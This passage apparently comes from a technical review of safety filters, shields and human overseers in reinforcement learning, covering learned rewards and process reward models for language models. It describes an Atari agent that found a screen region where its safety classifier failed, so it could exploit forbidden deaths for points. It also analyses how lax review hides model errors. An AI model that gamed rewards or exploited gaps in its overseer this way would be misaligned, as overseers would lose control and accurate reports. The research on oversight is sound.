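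Gadipudi and colleagues adapted CBF-RL for teams of robots. With a single robot, it worked about as well as their own method, with collisions in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that control their acceleration, collisions occurred in 23% to 67% of episodes. In the setting of the table above, the added reward terms cut soft actor-critic's collisions from 98.3% to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of robots reached their goals. Restoring the filter didn't help them arrive, so removing it didn't cause the low arrival rate. The cause is probably that the reward discourages approaching any obstacle, and every route through a crowd passes near one. These tests may be unfair to CBF-RL, which was designed for single robots. Gadipudi and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and they chose the penalty's weight from three candidates with one training run each.

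The size of the penalty can determine whether an agent still performs well after the filter is removed. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight behind a filter that simulates the next moments of flight and corrects any command that would leave the drone no safe way to continue. The penalty was a weight times the squared difference between the proposed and executed commands. The returns below exclude the penalty and measure only how closely the drone followed its path, with a maximum of 250.

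| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the drone flew well with the filter on but could hardly follow the path without it. The drop in return reflects worse flying, since the return deducts nothing for leaving the safe region. Presumably the policy relied on the filter for part of the steering. At a penalty weight of 10, the average return held up without the filter, although it varied much more from run to run. Without the filter, the drone still broke its safety limits at every weight.

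An engineer who tuned the penalty with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, because it gives the highest return in the middle column. That weight also produces one of the two collapses in the last column. A weight of 10 would have lowered the return in the middle column by about 3 points.

Penalties were less effective in an experiment with the game Snake. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to compete with another snake for apples. They rewarded the agents for winning by cutting the other snake off, which requires getting close to it. The shield estimated the chance of a collision over the next several moves and blocked risky moves. Some agents lost 100 points for every blocked move, the same penalty as for losing the game. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without.

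| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with it |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalties, blocking above 1% risk | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalties, blocking above 50% risk | 741 | 925 |

While the shield was on, the four agents were nearly indistinguishable. Without it, the agent trained behind a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the one that had never had a shield, and training with penalties closed less than half of that gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalizing moves that could lead to a crash later makes it harder to learn which move causes the crash. The strict shield also penalizes a move with a 2% risk of a crash as heavily as one that is certain to end in a crash. Penalties worked better for a more cautious agent that concentrated on apples, and the strict version clearly reduced its collisions. The researchers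 still recommend keeping the shield on after training.

### Forgetting what was dangerous

A penalty teaches an agent to avoid an action only for as long as the agent retains what it learned. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn the video game Pong for about four hours. The person blocked the agent from moving its paddle to the bottom of the screen, an area the researchers had declared off limits. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt.

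Long after it had mastered the game, the agent still attempted the forbidden move about once per hundred episodes. Randomness was one possible cause, because the agent sampled its moves from a probability distribution. Saunders and colleagues tested this by making the agent always take its most probable move, and also by switching learning off.

| | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
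|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching learning off reduced the attempts, but removing the randomness alone did not. This suggests that the agent forgets because, once it stops making a mistake, it gets no more examples of it, and updates from ordinary play gradually overwrite what it learned. The probability that the policy gave to a forbidden move fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%.

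An agent could therefore pass a test one day and fail it after more training behind the same safeguard, so the date of removal matters. In an experiment close to removal, Saunders and colleagues had a person block the forbidden moves at first, then left only the penalty in place. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode, yet the rate of violations levelled off above zero. Some later methods try to prevent this kind of forgetting. *FAITH*, for example, keeps earlier unsafe experiences in its filter's training data.

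In the same research, a safeguard also failed without anyone switching it off. In the game Road Runner, dying at the right moment on the first level let an agent repeat the level and collect more points. The classifier blocked these deaths until, after 16 million frames of play, the agent found a corner of the screen where the classifier didn't recognise them. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer. Twenty minutes of correcting the training labels, followed by retraining, cut the rate by a factor of 20.

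### Sudden and gradual removal

If an agent can keep learning, its safeguard can be removed in stages. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six small grid worlds where they could see only part of their surroundings. In two of the conditions, a shield protected the agent for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. The researchers then switched the shield off at once in one condition, and in the other applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An agent could commit at most one violation per episode, and the figures are averages over the six worlds.

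| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |

After the sudden removal, agents committed a violation in nearly half of the remaining training episodes. Gradual removal closely resembles Orseau and Armstrong's deliberately failing interruptions, except that the gradual phase eventually ends. The shield occasionally lets a forbidden action through, so the agent experiences the real penalty and can adjust while the shield still blocks most of its mistakes. The count of 27 violations includes episodes in which the shield was still often active, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agents had learned to behave safely without it.

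In these grid worlds, agents that never had a shield did worst after training, apparently the opposite of the result in Snake. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. Rewards in the grid worlds are rare, and in one of them an unshielded agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes. The shield kept agents alive long enough to learn the task, whereas the Snake agent could learn its game without a shield.

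The tests also differ. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the safeguard was removed, while Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies. Continued learning shows how quickly an agent can recover, but testing a fixed policy is the better way to judge what the agent had learned by the time the safeguard was switched off.

### Adding a filter after training

Adding a filter after training did less damage in the quadrotor experiment than removing one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained drones without a filter, and their average return fell from 222.1 to 200.2 when a filter was added. The best drones trained with the filter averaged 214.1. Adding the filter also made the commands jerkier, a known problem with policies trained without their filter. On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the policy trained without a filter scored 263.5 with one added,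 compared with 316.1 for the best policy trained with the filter.

In simulation, adding a filter late lowered the score by about 22 points, while removing one lowered it by about 200 when the penalty was weak. This difference makes sense if a late filter only restricts a policy that can already fly, whereas removing a filter exposes a policy that can't fly without it. However, the drones trained without a filter broke the safety limits in 83% of training steps, which would be unacceptable with real hardware near people.

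How a new filter intervenes also affects how well the policy performs. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) added a filter to robot policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The robots were in an unsafe state 56% of the time without the filter and had no violations with it, and they completed about 80% of their tasks either way. This filter slows the robot down along the path it was already following, which keeps it in the kind of states it was trained on. In simulation, the success rate was 51% higher than with a barrier filter of the type used on the robot teams. Because these policies were learned by imitation, the result concerns behaviour and is not direct evidence about value estimates.

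### Failed policies and wrong values

Collisions, wins and returns measure how well a policy performed. The error in a value estimate is the difference between the return it predicts and the return that follows, and poor performance alone doesn't show how large that error is.

In the robot teams' reward function, reaching a goal adds at least 300 and hitting an obstacle subtracts 30, so a robot that hits one obstacle and still arrives loses at most a tenth of the goal reward. The soft actor-critic robots always arrived, so their critic's prediction at the start of an episode might have been only slightly too high, even though they crashed in 98.3% of episodes. The error could be much larger just before a crash, when the critic compares actions.

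*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which behaviour stays safe while the values deteriorate. Agents were trained on Atari games with both recorded data and new play. One version had a shield that replaced unsafe actions, but its update targets still used the actions the policy would have chosen without the shield. The critic therefore relied on values for actions the shield never allowed, like the delivery robot's value for driving on, which stayed at its starting point. The agent's score collapsed partway through training, although the agent went about as long before its first violation as the version with corrected targets.

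Cai and colleagues' evidence about the values themselves is indirect. They tracked the temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimate and its update target, and the disagreement among several critics trained in parallel. Both grew sharply. These are signs of instability, but they don't measure accuracy, since an estimate can fit its data as well as the delivery robot's 8.81 did and still be wrong under a new regime. They also did not remove the shield or compare the critics' predictions with actual returns. The paper looks unfinished, with two figures captioned "ready to fill". In its main experiments, on six mostly different games, leaving out the corrected targets lowered scores by 13% to 33%, which is much milder than a collapse.

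The quadrotor returns can be used to roughly estimate a value error. If a policy stays fixed and its value estimate was correct under the old safeguards, the error after the safeguards change equals the change in return. The drone with the weakest penalty earned 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it, so a prediction that was accurate with the filter would be 19 times the actual return without it. This is an inference, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report returns but not predictions, and their training used returns with the penalty subtracted.

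None of the experiments above compares predicted with actual return after a safeguard is removed. This comparison would take little extra work where researchers already run unfiltered tests and have kept the critic. They would record the critic's prediction at the start of each episode and add up the discounted rewards that follow, both with the safeguard on and with it off. The runs with the safeguard on are necessary because a learned critic may be inaccurate even under its own training regime, and only the additional error is due to the removal. Predictions made close to a hazard would need a separate comparison, since a large error in a state that the agent seldom reaches may barely affect an average over starting states.

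## When is a learned reward really a value estimate for the old conditions?

If value estimates go wrong when a safeguard changes, an engineer can discard them and compute new ones from the old reward, if somebody wrote that reward down. A robot's crash, for example, carries the same penalty no matter who is watching. For many tasks, though, nobody can write the reward down, so a program infers it from an expert's behaviour or from a person's choices between pairs of clips. The inferred reward may already contain part of the old value function, in which case it also goes out of date when the safeguard changes.

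### A reward that contains the future

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of altering a reward that never changes which policy is best:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. The designer can assign each state any potential Φ, except that Φ must be zero once the task has ended. The agent gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state. The agent can't choose where it starts, so the additions don't give any policy an advantage over another. Designers use this "shaping" to speed up learning, because it can make the reward from a distant goal arrive earlier.

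Suppose a robot can be at the depot, at the customer's door or in a ditch. The reward is 0 for taking the short route and −4 for taking the long one. Reaching the customer adds 10, landing in the ditch adds −100, and either one ends the trip. A guard rail keeps the robot on the road when it takes the short route. With the rail up and γ = 1, the values are 10 at the depot, 10 at the customer's door and −100 in the ditch. The last column of the table uses these values as the potential.

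| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, short route | 0 | 0 |
| Depot, long route | −4 | −4 |
| At the customer's door | 10 | 0 |
| In the ditch | −100 | 0 |

At the depot, shaping adds the customer's value of 10 and subtracts the depot's value of 10, because both routes lead to the customer while the rail is up. In the last two rows the trip ends, so shaping only subtracts the state's own value.

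With the rail in place, both columns favour the short route by 4. Without the rail, the short route ends in the ditch. The short route is then worth −100 and the long route 6 under the true reward, but 0 and −4 under the shaped reward. A robot that replans with the shaped reward and a perfect map of the new road still drives into the ditch. More data about the ditch wouldn't help, because the ditch's shaped reward is 0. Shaping moved the loss of 100 to the step that enters the ditch, and no step entered the ditch under the old transitions.

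The shaped reward would still work if it took the next state as an input. Entering the ditch would then score 0 − 100 − 10 = −110, and the robot would take the long route. The problem arises when a reward depends only on the state and the action, because it was calculated from the action's old destination. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to explain why inferred rewards can fail in new surroundings.

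### What a program learns by imitating an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. In Fu and colleagues' version, a policy tries to act like the expert while a classifier tries to tell their actions apart. The classifier's estimate that an action came from the expert is

D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and f is the learned function that engineers hope to use as a reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than 50%. That requires exp f to equal π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities.

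The method assumes an expert who values some randomness and therefore picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The logarithm of an action's probability is then Q(s, a) − V(s), the action's advantage, which compares the action with what the expert could expect from that state. At the depot with the rail up, this expert takes the short route 98.2% of the time. The learned f is −0.02 for the short route, −4.02 for the long route and 0 in the ditch. Apart from the 0.02, these values match the shaped column of the table. An unrestricted learned reward is therefore the optimal advantage for the training environment, which is a kind of value estimate.

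Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split the function in two:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward g takes only the current state as input, so it cannot directly encode where an action leads, and h can represent the shaping. If each action has a single certain outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, g should match the true reward and h should match the value function, each up to a constant.

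They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of transitions considered. They prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is disentangled for all transitions if the true reward is also state-only and the environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. They also prove that a reward disentangled for all transitions must be state-only.

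The depot fails both conditions of the first theorem while the rail is up. The charge of 4 belongs to an action rather than a state, though a designer could fix that by making the long road its own state. The ditch is a harder problem to solve. No route leads there, so it has no link to any other state, and g could assign it any number. A perfect safeguard can therefore break a condition that the theorem's guarantee requires.

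### A moved wall and an injured ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward. The unrestricted version recovered the advantage, and under new transitions it led to a policy only slightly better than random.

In a maze task, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left during training. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go round on the right. Policies trained on the unrestricted rewards headed for the old path, which was now blocked. Only policies trained on rewards from the state-only version of Fu and colleagues' method reached the goal consistently.

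The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its front legs. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, while a new policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A new policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130.3, closing about half the gap between them, by turning to face forwards and crawling on the two hind legs. An older method that judges whole runs scored −43.4 with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states doesn't help if the method learns the reward badly.

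*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) repeated the ant test with two other state-only methods, which scored 141.1 and 145.5. Its table lists −29.9 for the copied policy, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze. Three rather different algorithms thus scored within about 15 points of one another, all less than half the true reward's score. Making the reward depend only on the state seems to matter more than the adversarial training.

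In Ni and colleagues' runs, the adversarial method also imitated poorly, never earning more than 19% of the expert's return despite heavy tuning. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends the method and attributes its problems to the algorithms paired with it. Soft actor-critic, which Ni and colleagues used, imitates well if the policy gets several updates for each update of the classifier. But soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old transitions. The paper recommends learning the reward with a standard algorithm that lacks this bonus, then using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy. In five transfer tests, including one with an ant whose legs were twice as long, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true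 reward.

A learned reward can also fail for reasons unrelated to transitions. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and infers that it should avoid laptops, when the person was trying to keep liquid away from electronics. That robot would make mistakes in a new room even if every action had the same effects there as before.

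### Two buttons with the same effect

Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in the decomposability condition. In their counterexample, the middle of three states leads to all three with equal probability, and each outer state leads only to itself. They argue that the method cannot extract a disentangled reward there, even though every state is linked. They propose requiring instead that P − I have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and n is the number of states. This rules out environments with two separate traps.

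A smaller example shows that the two conditions are not sufficient. Suppose an agent moves between rooms X and Y by pressing one of two buttons, each of which sends it to X or Y with equal probability. Each room leads to both rooms, and there are no traps. The true reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y, but the expert has no reason to prefer either button, so a reward of 0 in X and 1 in Y explains its behaviour equally well. If the buttons are rewired so that one always leads to X and the other to Y, the two rewards make opposite buttons optimal.

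Fu and colleagues assume in their proof that all states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. This is right when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for each action, and identical buttons always meet that condition.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that does detect this case. They subtract each action's transition matrix from the first action's and stack the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1, which means the actions must differ enough in where they lead. For the two buttons, every difference is zero, so the condition fails.

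Safeguards often make two buttons do the same thing, as in the action aliasing described earlier. Aliasing should also affect anyone who tries to infer a reward by watching an expert behind a filter, since the expert has no reason to avoid proposals that the filter makes harmless. (This is an inference from the rank condition, and none of these papers tests it.)

### Experts under two regimes

Even when the actions do differ, one expert leaves a great deal open if the reward may depend on actions. Rolland and colleagues start from the fact that, for any value function v whatsoever, the reward

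r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

explains an expert with policy π, where λ is the weight the expert puts on randomness. There are as many free numbers as there are states. A second expert with the same reward but different transitions gives another such family, and the true reward has to belong to both.

To see how this helps in the depot example, let λ be 20, so that experts vary their choices enough to be informative. An expert takes the short route on 55% of trips with the rail up and on 0.5% with it gone. Multiplying the log odds by 20 gives the short route's lead over the long one, which is 4 with the rail and −106 without it. With the rail up, both routes end at the customer's door, so the 4 is purely the difference in cost between them. The fall of 110 must then come from the short route ending in the ditch instead, so the ditch is 110 worse than a delivery, which is correct.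 If λ is unknown, we can still infer from the same two percentages that the ditch is worse than a delivery by 27.5 times the extra cost of the long route.

The general test is again the rank of a matrix, which has to equal 2n − 1 for two experts. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues could recover the reward from two experts whose moves went astray 20% and 40% of the time. But if the state includes something that no action affects, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough, because experts' choices can't show whether they like rain if nothing they do affects whether it rains.

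For the same reason, this ambiguity need not matter for decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards inferred from two environments give the right policy in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with changeable wind, observing four experts was enough to predict the best behaviour under other wind patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but observing two experts facing mild swings in productivity was still enough to predict behaviour under much larger swings.

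A rank condition is either met or not, even when two regimes differ only slightly, and small errors in estimated transitions can change a rank. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a graded measure of how different two sets of transitions are. They prove that observing two experts under sufficiently different transitions is enough to learn a reward that transfers to any new transitions, and that one expert can be enough when the change is local. For a planned change of safeguard, this suggests that a few weeks of records from a clearly laxer regime may be more useful than years of records from the usual one. The expert has to know about the change, though, because one who hadn't noticed that the rail was gone would keep taking the short route, and an observer would wrongly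 conclude that ditches are harmless.

Sometimes the safeguard is a rule that the expert obeys. Suppose a courier earns 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one, and meets a hazard on 20% of short trips but never on long ones. The company allows hazards on at most 10% of all trips, so the courier takes the short route half the time. An observer who doesn't know the rule concludes that the courier has no preference between the routes, and infers a penalty of 20 per hazard, since 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. If the company drops the rule, the courier will always take the short route, but the two routes will still be equal under the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain assumptions, safety constraints are equivalent to a penalty of this kind. They warn that a reward containing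 the penalty may not carry over to other transitions or constraints.

### The same problem in economics

Economists came to this problem separately, through dynamic discrete choice models, which infer what people want from a series of decisions, such as when a bus company replaces an engine. These models belong to the structural tradition described earlier. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that the standard versions of inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice are the same model. Economists assume that the decision-maker has small, unobserved reasons for each choice, while computer scientists assume that the expert values randomness. With a discount factor of 0, the model reduces to the one-period choice model associated with McFadden, who forecast the BART ridership.

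They also prove that the logarithm of the observed policy can replace the unknown reward when an analyst compares two policies. Every reward consistent with the behaviour gives the same difference in value between the two policies. The result holds for the transitions and discount factor under which people made their choices, and generally fails for others. An analyst could use it to compare delivery policies while the rail is in place, but not to decide whether to remove the rail.

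To get a single reward, economists commonly add a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one reference action in each state to zero. This can be sensible if the reference action is to do nothing, but it would be a mistake at the depot. If the short route is the reference action there, the normalised reward is 0 for the short route and −4 for the long route. It is also 0 at the customer's door and in the ditch, because those states offer only one action. These are the same rewards as in the shaped column.

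### What comparisons can settle

Preferences between clips look like a better source. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains unknown about the reward with unlimited data of various kinds.

| Source of data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Action values | How an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
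| Behaviour of an expert who picks better actions more often | The same, and any shaping |
| Behaviour of an expert who always acts optimally | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for steps that cannot happen |

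Under the 95% overseer, proposing to drive on at the hazard has an average reward of −5.95 if a crash gives −100 and a stop gives −1. The average is the same if a crash gives 0 and a stop gives −6.26. When the overseer leaves, every such proposal ends in a crash, so the average becomes −100 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new transitions differ from the old, any average is possible under some reward that fits the action values perfectly. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of a step, and it does not hold if they depend only on the state and action.

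Comparing clips avoids this problem because a rater can compare a clip of a crash directly with a clip of a stop. How bad a crash is would stay unknown only if a perfect overseer made crashes impossible. The noise in the comparisons has to follow a known pattern, because how often raters disagree is used to infer how far apart two clips are in reward. Skalse and colleagues also assume that people judge a clip by the reward within it.

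### Preferences that reflect the best next move

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) doubt that people compare clips of behaviour by the reward within them. Suppose each step in a task gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows the agent taking two steps away from its goal while another shows it taking two steps towards it. Both clips contain a reward of −2, but most people would prefer the second, because the first leaves the agent four steps further from the goal than it could have been. Knox and colleagues call this shortfall regret, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that it fitted people's preferences better than the reward within the clip.

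The usual training method fits a score to each step so that raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. If raters judge by regret, the score that fits is the optimal advantage. A program that then treats this score as a reward makes the same substitution as the unrestricted imitation learner.

In an unchanged environment this can be harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of exactly 0 and every other action scores below 0, so an agent that maximises the total picks the best action each time. This argument doesn't depend on the transitions, which is a drawback once they change. An agent that always picks the old best action still collects 0, the highest total possible, whatever the new transitions are. Training on this reward in the new environment would therefore reproduce the old policy, as it did at the depot.

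Errors in learned scores cause trouble even when conditions stay the same. Comparing clips of equal length can't determine the scores' overall level, because adding 1 to every step leaves every comparison unchanged. If some loop of steps then has a positive total, an undiscounted agent will circle forever instead of finishing, and if all loops have negative totals, it will finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. Treating the score as a reward performed differently from picking the highest-scoring action in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward there, brought the level closer to the correct one but did not fully correct it.

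A program generated all the preferences in these tests using the regret formula, so the tests show only what follows if people judge by regret. The evidence that people do judge this way comes from other sources.

### A rater who trusts the overseer

None of Knox and colleagues' tests includes a safeguard or a change of transitions, so applying their argument to either is an inference. Suppose a rater compares two clips of the delivery robot at a hazard, one in which it decides to drive on and one in which it stops. The rater knows that an overseer is on duty and judges each decision by what is likely to follow. At a catch rate of 95%, stopping is better by 4.95, and on the scale that Knox and colleagues use, the rater would prefer it in 99% of comparisons. At a catch rate of 99.9%, stopping is better by only 0.1, and the rater would prefer it in 52% of comparisons.

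If driving on also saves time that the rater values at 0.5, stopping is still clearly better under the 95% overseer, but driving on is better by 0.4 under the 99.9% overseer. A model fitted to the rater's choices under the 99.9% overseer will score it that way. The rater is right, because the risk is small while the overseer is there. But engineers who treat the fitted score as a reward and keep using it after the overseer leaves will train the robot to drive into hazards where each crash counts as −100.

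A clip that shows a crash may not correct this. Luck cancels out in the regret formula, so a rater who follows it treats the crash as the one case in a thousand that the overseer missed. Real raters would probably react more strongly to the crash. The effect should also be weaker for raters who don't know about the overseer, or who judge only what is on screen. Engineers could measure it by showing the same clips to two groups of raters, telling one that an overseer is on duty and the other that nobody is, and comparing the rewards fitted to each group's judgments.

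## Do reward models for language models stay accurate when conditions change?

Developers of language models often fit a preference reward model to raters' choices between two answers to the same request. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until σ(r(A) − r(B)) matches how often raters prefer answer A to B, where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. As with the clips of behaviour, comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so a single score isn't a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a preference model whose scores, read as probabilities, implied that 90% of answers were correct when 47% were.

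A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Paying people to label every step is expensive, so developers often have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how many attempts reach the correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight attempts per step. Their "soft" label is the share of attempts that succeed, and their "hard" label is 1 if any attempt does.

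The soft label estimates the chance that a particular model, continuing from this step, will reach a correct final answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, that chance is the state value V of the partial solution under that model's policy. A process reward model fitted to such labels is therefore a value function for the model that wrote the continuations. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because they want a process reward model to check whether the current step is right. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) instead defines an agent's process reward model as the Q-function of its policy.

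Hard labels also depend on the model that continues from the step. Suppose a step contains a mistake from which one model recovers 10% of the time and a stronger one 30% of the time. If a step is labelled correct when at least one of eight attempts succeeds, this faulty step will be labelled correct 57% of the time with the weaker model and 94% of the time with the stronger one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes some of this overestimation to reflection, in which a model goes back over its own reasoning. A mistake repaired this way resembles a masked cost, except that the model repairs it, not a safeguard.

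Zhang and colleagues compared scorers trained on step labels from three sources. They measured how well each scorer found the first mistake in a solution, using an F1 score out of 100 that also penalizes false alarms, and how often the answer it scored highest out of eight was correct.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake | Picking from eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
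| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgment | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

This is roughly what one would expect if sampled continuations produce a value function, which is better at predicting how a solution will turn out than at finding its errors. The last column is weak support, though, because its figures differ by only a point and taking the most common of the eight answers reached 66.2%, better than any of the scorers.

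### Two sources of error

A scorer fitted to one model's continuations often goes on to guide another model. In October 2026 Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error in two. Let r be the score of a partial solution, q₁ the chance that the old model finishes it correctly, and q₂ the chance that the new model does. Then

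**r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)**

The equation always holds, because q₁ cancels. The term r − q₁ is a fitting error, which more or better training data can reduce. The term q₁ − q₂ is a policy gap, which remains even if the scorer fits the old model perfectly. Often a strong model produces the labels and a weaker one uses the scorer. The gap is then positive, and the scores are too high.

Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts using an 8-billion-parameter scorer for problems that include images. To study the fitting error, they compared its scores with held-out labels from the same source as its training labels. The errors centred on zero for a familiar set of problems but were much larger for geometry problems excluded from training.

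They then had a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 16 times. The scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. This test measures the total error, r − q₂, which combines the fitting error and the policy gap. On the familiar problems, the fitting error probably averaged close to zero, as it had in the earlier test, so most of the bias there is plausibly due to the weaker model. On the unfamiliar problems, the test can't separate the two errors, but having both models finish the same partial solutions would have done so.

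*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) paired one scorer with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The scorer's input doesn't identify the model, so a partial solution gets the same score regardless of which model has to finish it. The paper measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates after grouping similar predictions. On a standard set of competition problems, the error was 28 percentage points for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and 10 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

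Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models and for harder problems. But on their harder set, the error is smaller for the Llama model (24 points) than for the Qwen model (35 points), the reverse of their order on the easier set. One possible reason is that each model wrote its own partial solutions, and the weakest model's steps may have been bad enough to earn low scores. Both the fitting error and the policy gap would then differ between models.

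Inflated scores matter when a decision depends on their size, but do no harm if they are only used to rank candidates and are all inflated alike. Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many attempts each question needed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 2 when p is 0.9 and 13 when p is 0.3. With the uncorrected scores, their procedure made about one attempt per question for every model. Llama-3.2-1B then got 23% of the competition problems right, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts. After Park and colleagues recalibrated the scorer on sampled continuations, the same model got 46% right with about 41 attempts per question.

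However, a high score doesn't prove that the policy has changed. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that one 7-billion-parameter scorer accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. They trace such errors partly to lopsided training data. In a widely used set of human labels, 73% of the steps are correct, although only 14% of the complete solutions are.

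### The same equation with a reviewer

The equation also applies if the oversight regime changes and the model stays the same. If q₁ is the chance of success under the old regime and q₂ is the chance under the new one, the term q₁ − q₂ is a regime gap.

Suppose a language model writes patches for a billing program, and a scorer predicts from a half-finished patch whether the program will end up working. Left alone, the model finishes this patch correctly 60% of the time. A human reviewer catches 75% of the faulty versions, and somebody fixes them, so the program ends up working in 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 90% of cases. The scorer, trained on these outcomes, gives the patch 0.93. Then the reviewer's workload grows and the catch rate falls to 25%. The program now works in 70% of cases, and the score is too high by

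0.93 − 0.70 = (0.93 − 0.90) + (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.03 + 0.20

Now suppose the company also switches to a cheaper model that finishes the patch correctly only 40% of the time. (All these figures are invented, and they assume that neither model writes differently when nobody is checking.)

| | Reviewer catches 75% | Reviewer catches 25% | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 70% | 60% |
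| Cheaper model | 85% | 55% | 40% |

With both changes, the score is 0.38 too high. The share of that error due to the cheaper model depends on which change comes first. Switching to the cheaper model lowers success by 5 points under the strict reviewer and by 15 under the lax one. Strict review therefore makes the cheaper model look nearly as good as the original, much as the strict overseer made careless warehouse staff look harmless.

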